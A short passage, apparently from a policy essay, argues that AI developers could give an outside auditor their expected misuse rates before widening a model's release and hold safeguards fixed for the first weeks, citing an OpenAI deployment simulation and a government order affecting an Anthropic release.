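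No published study appears to have tracked a developer's estimate of misuse from a limited release to a public one. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes closest, but it concerned a series of models that the public could already use. A developer could easily fill much of this gap by giving an outside auditor its expected rates of attempted and successful misuse before widening access, then keeping the safeguards fixed for the first few weeks unless something went badly wrong. If Anthropic had done this in June, the government's order would still have ruined the first attempt, but the auditor could have checked the company's estimates in July.
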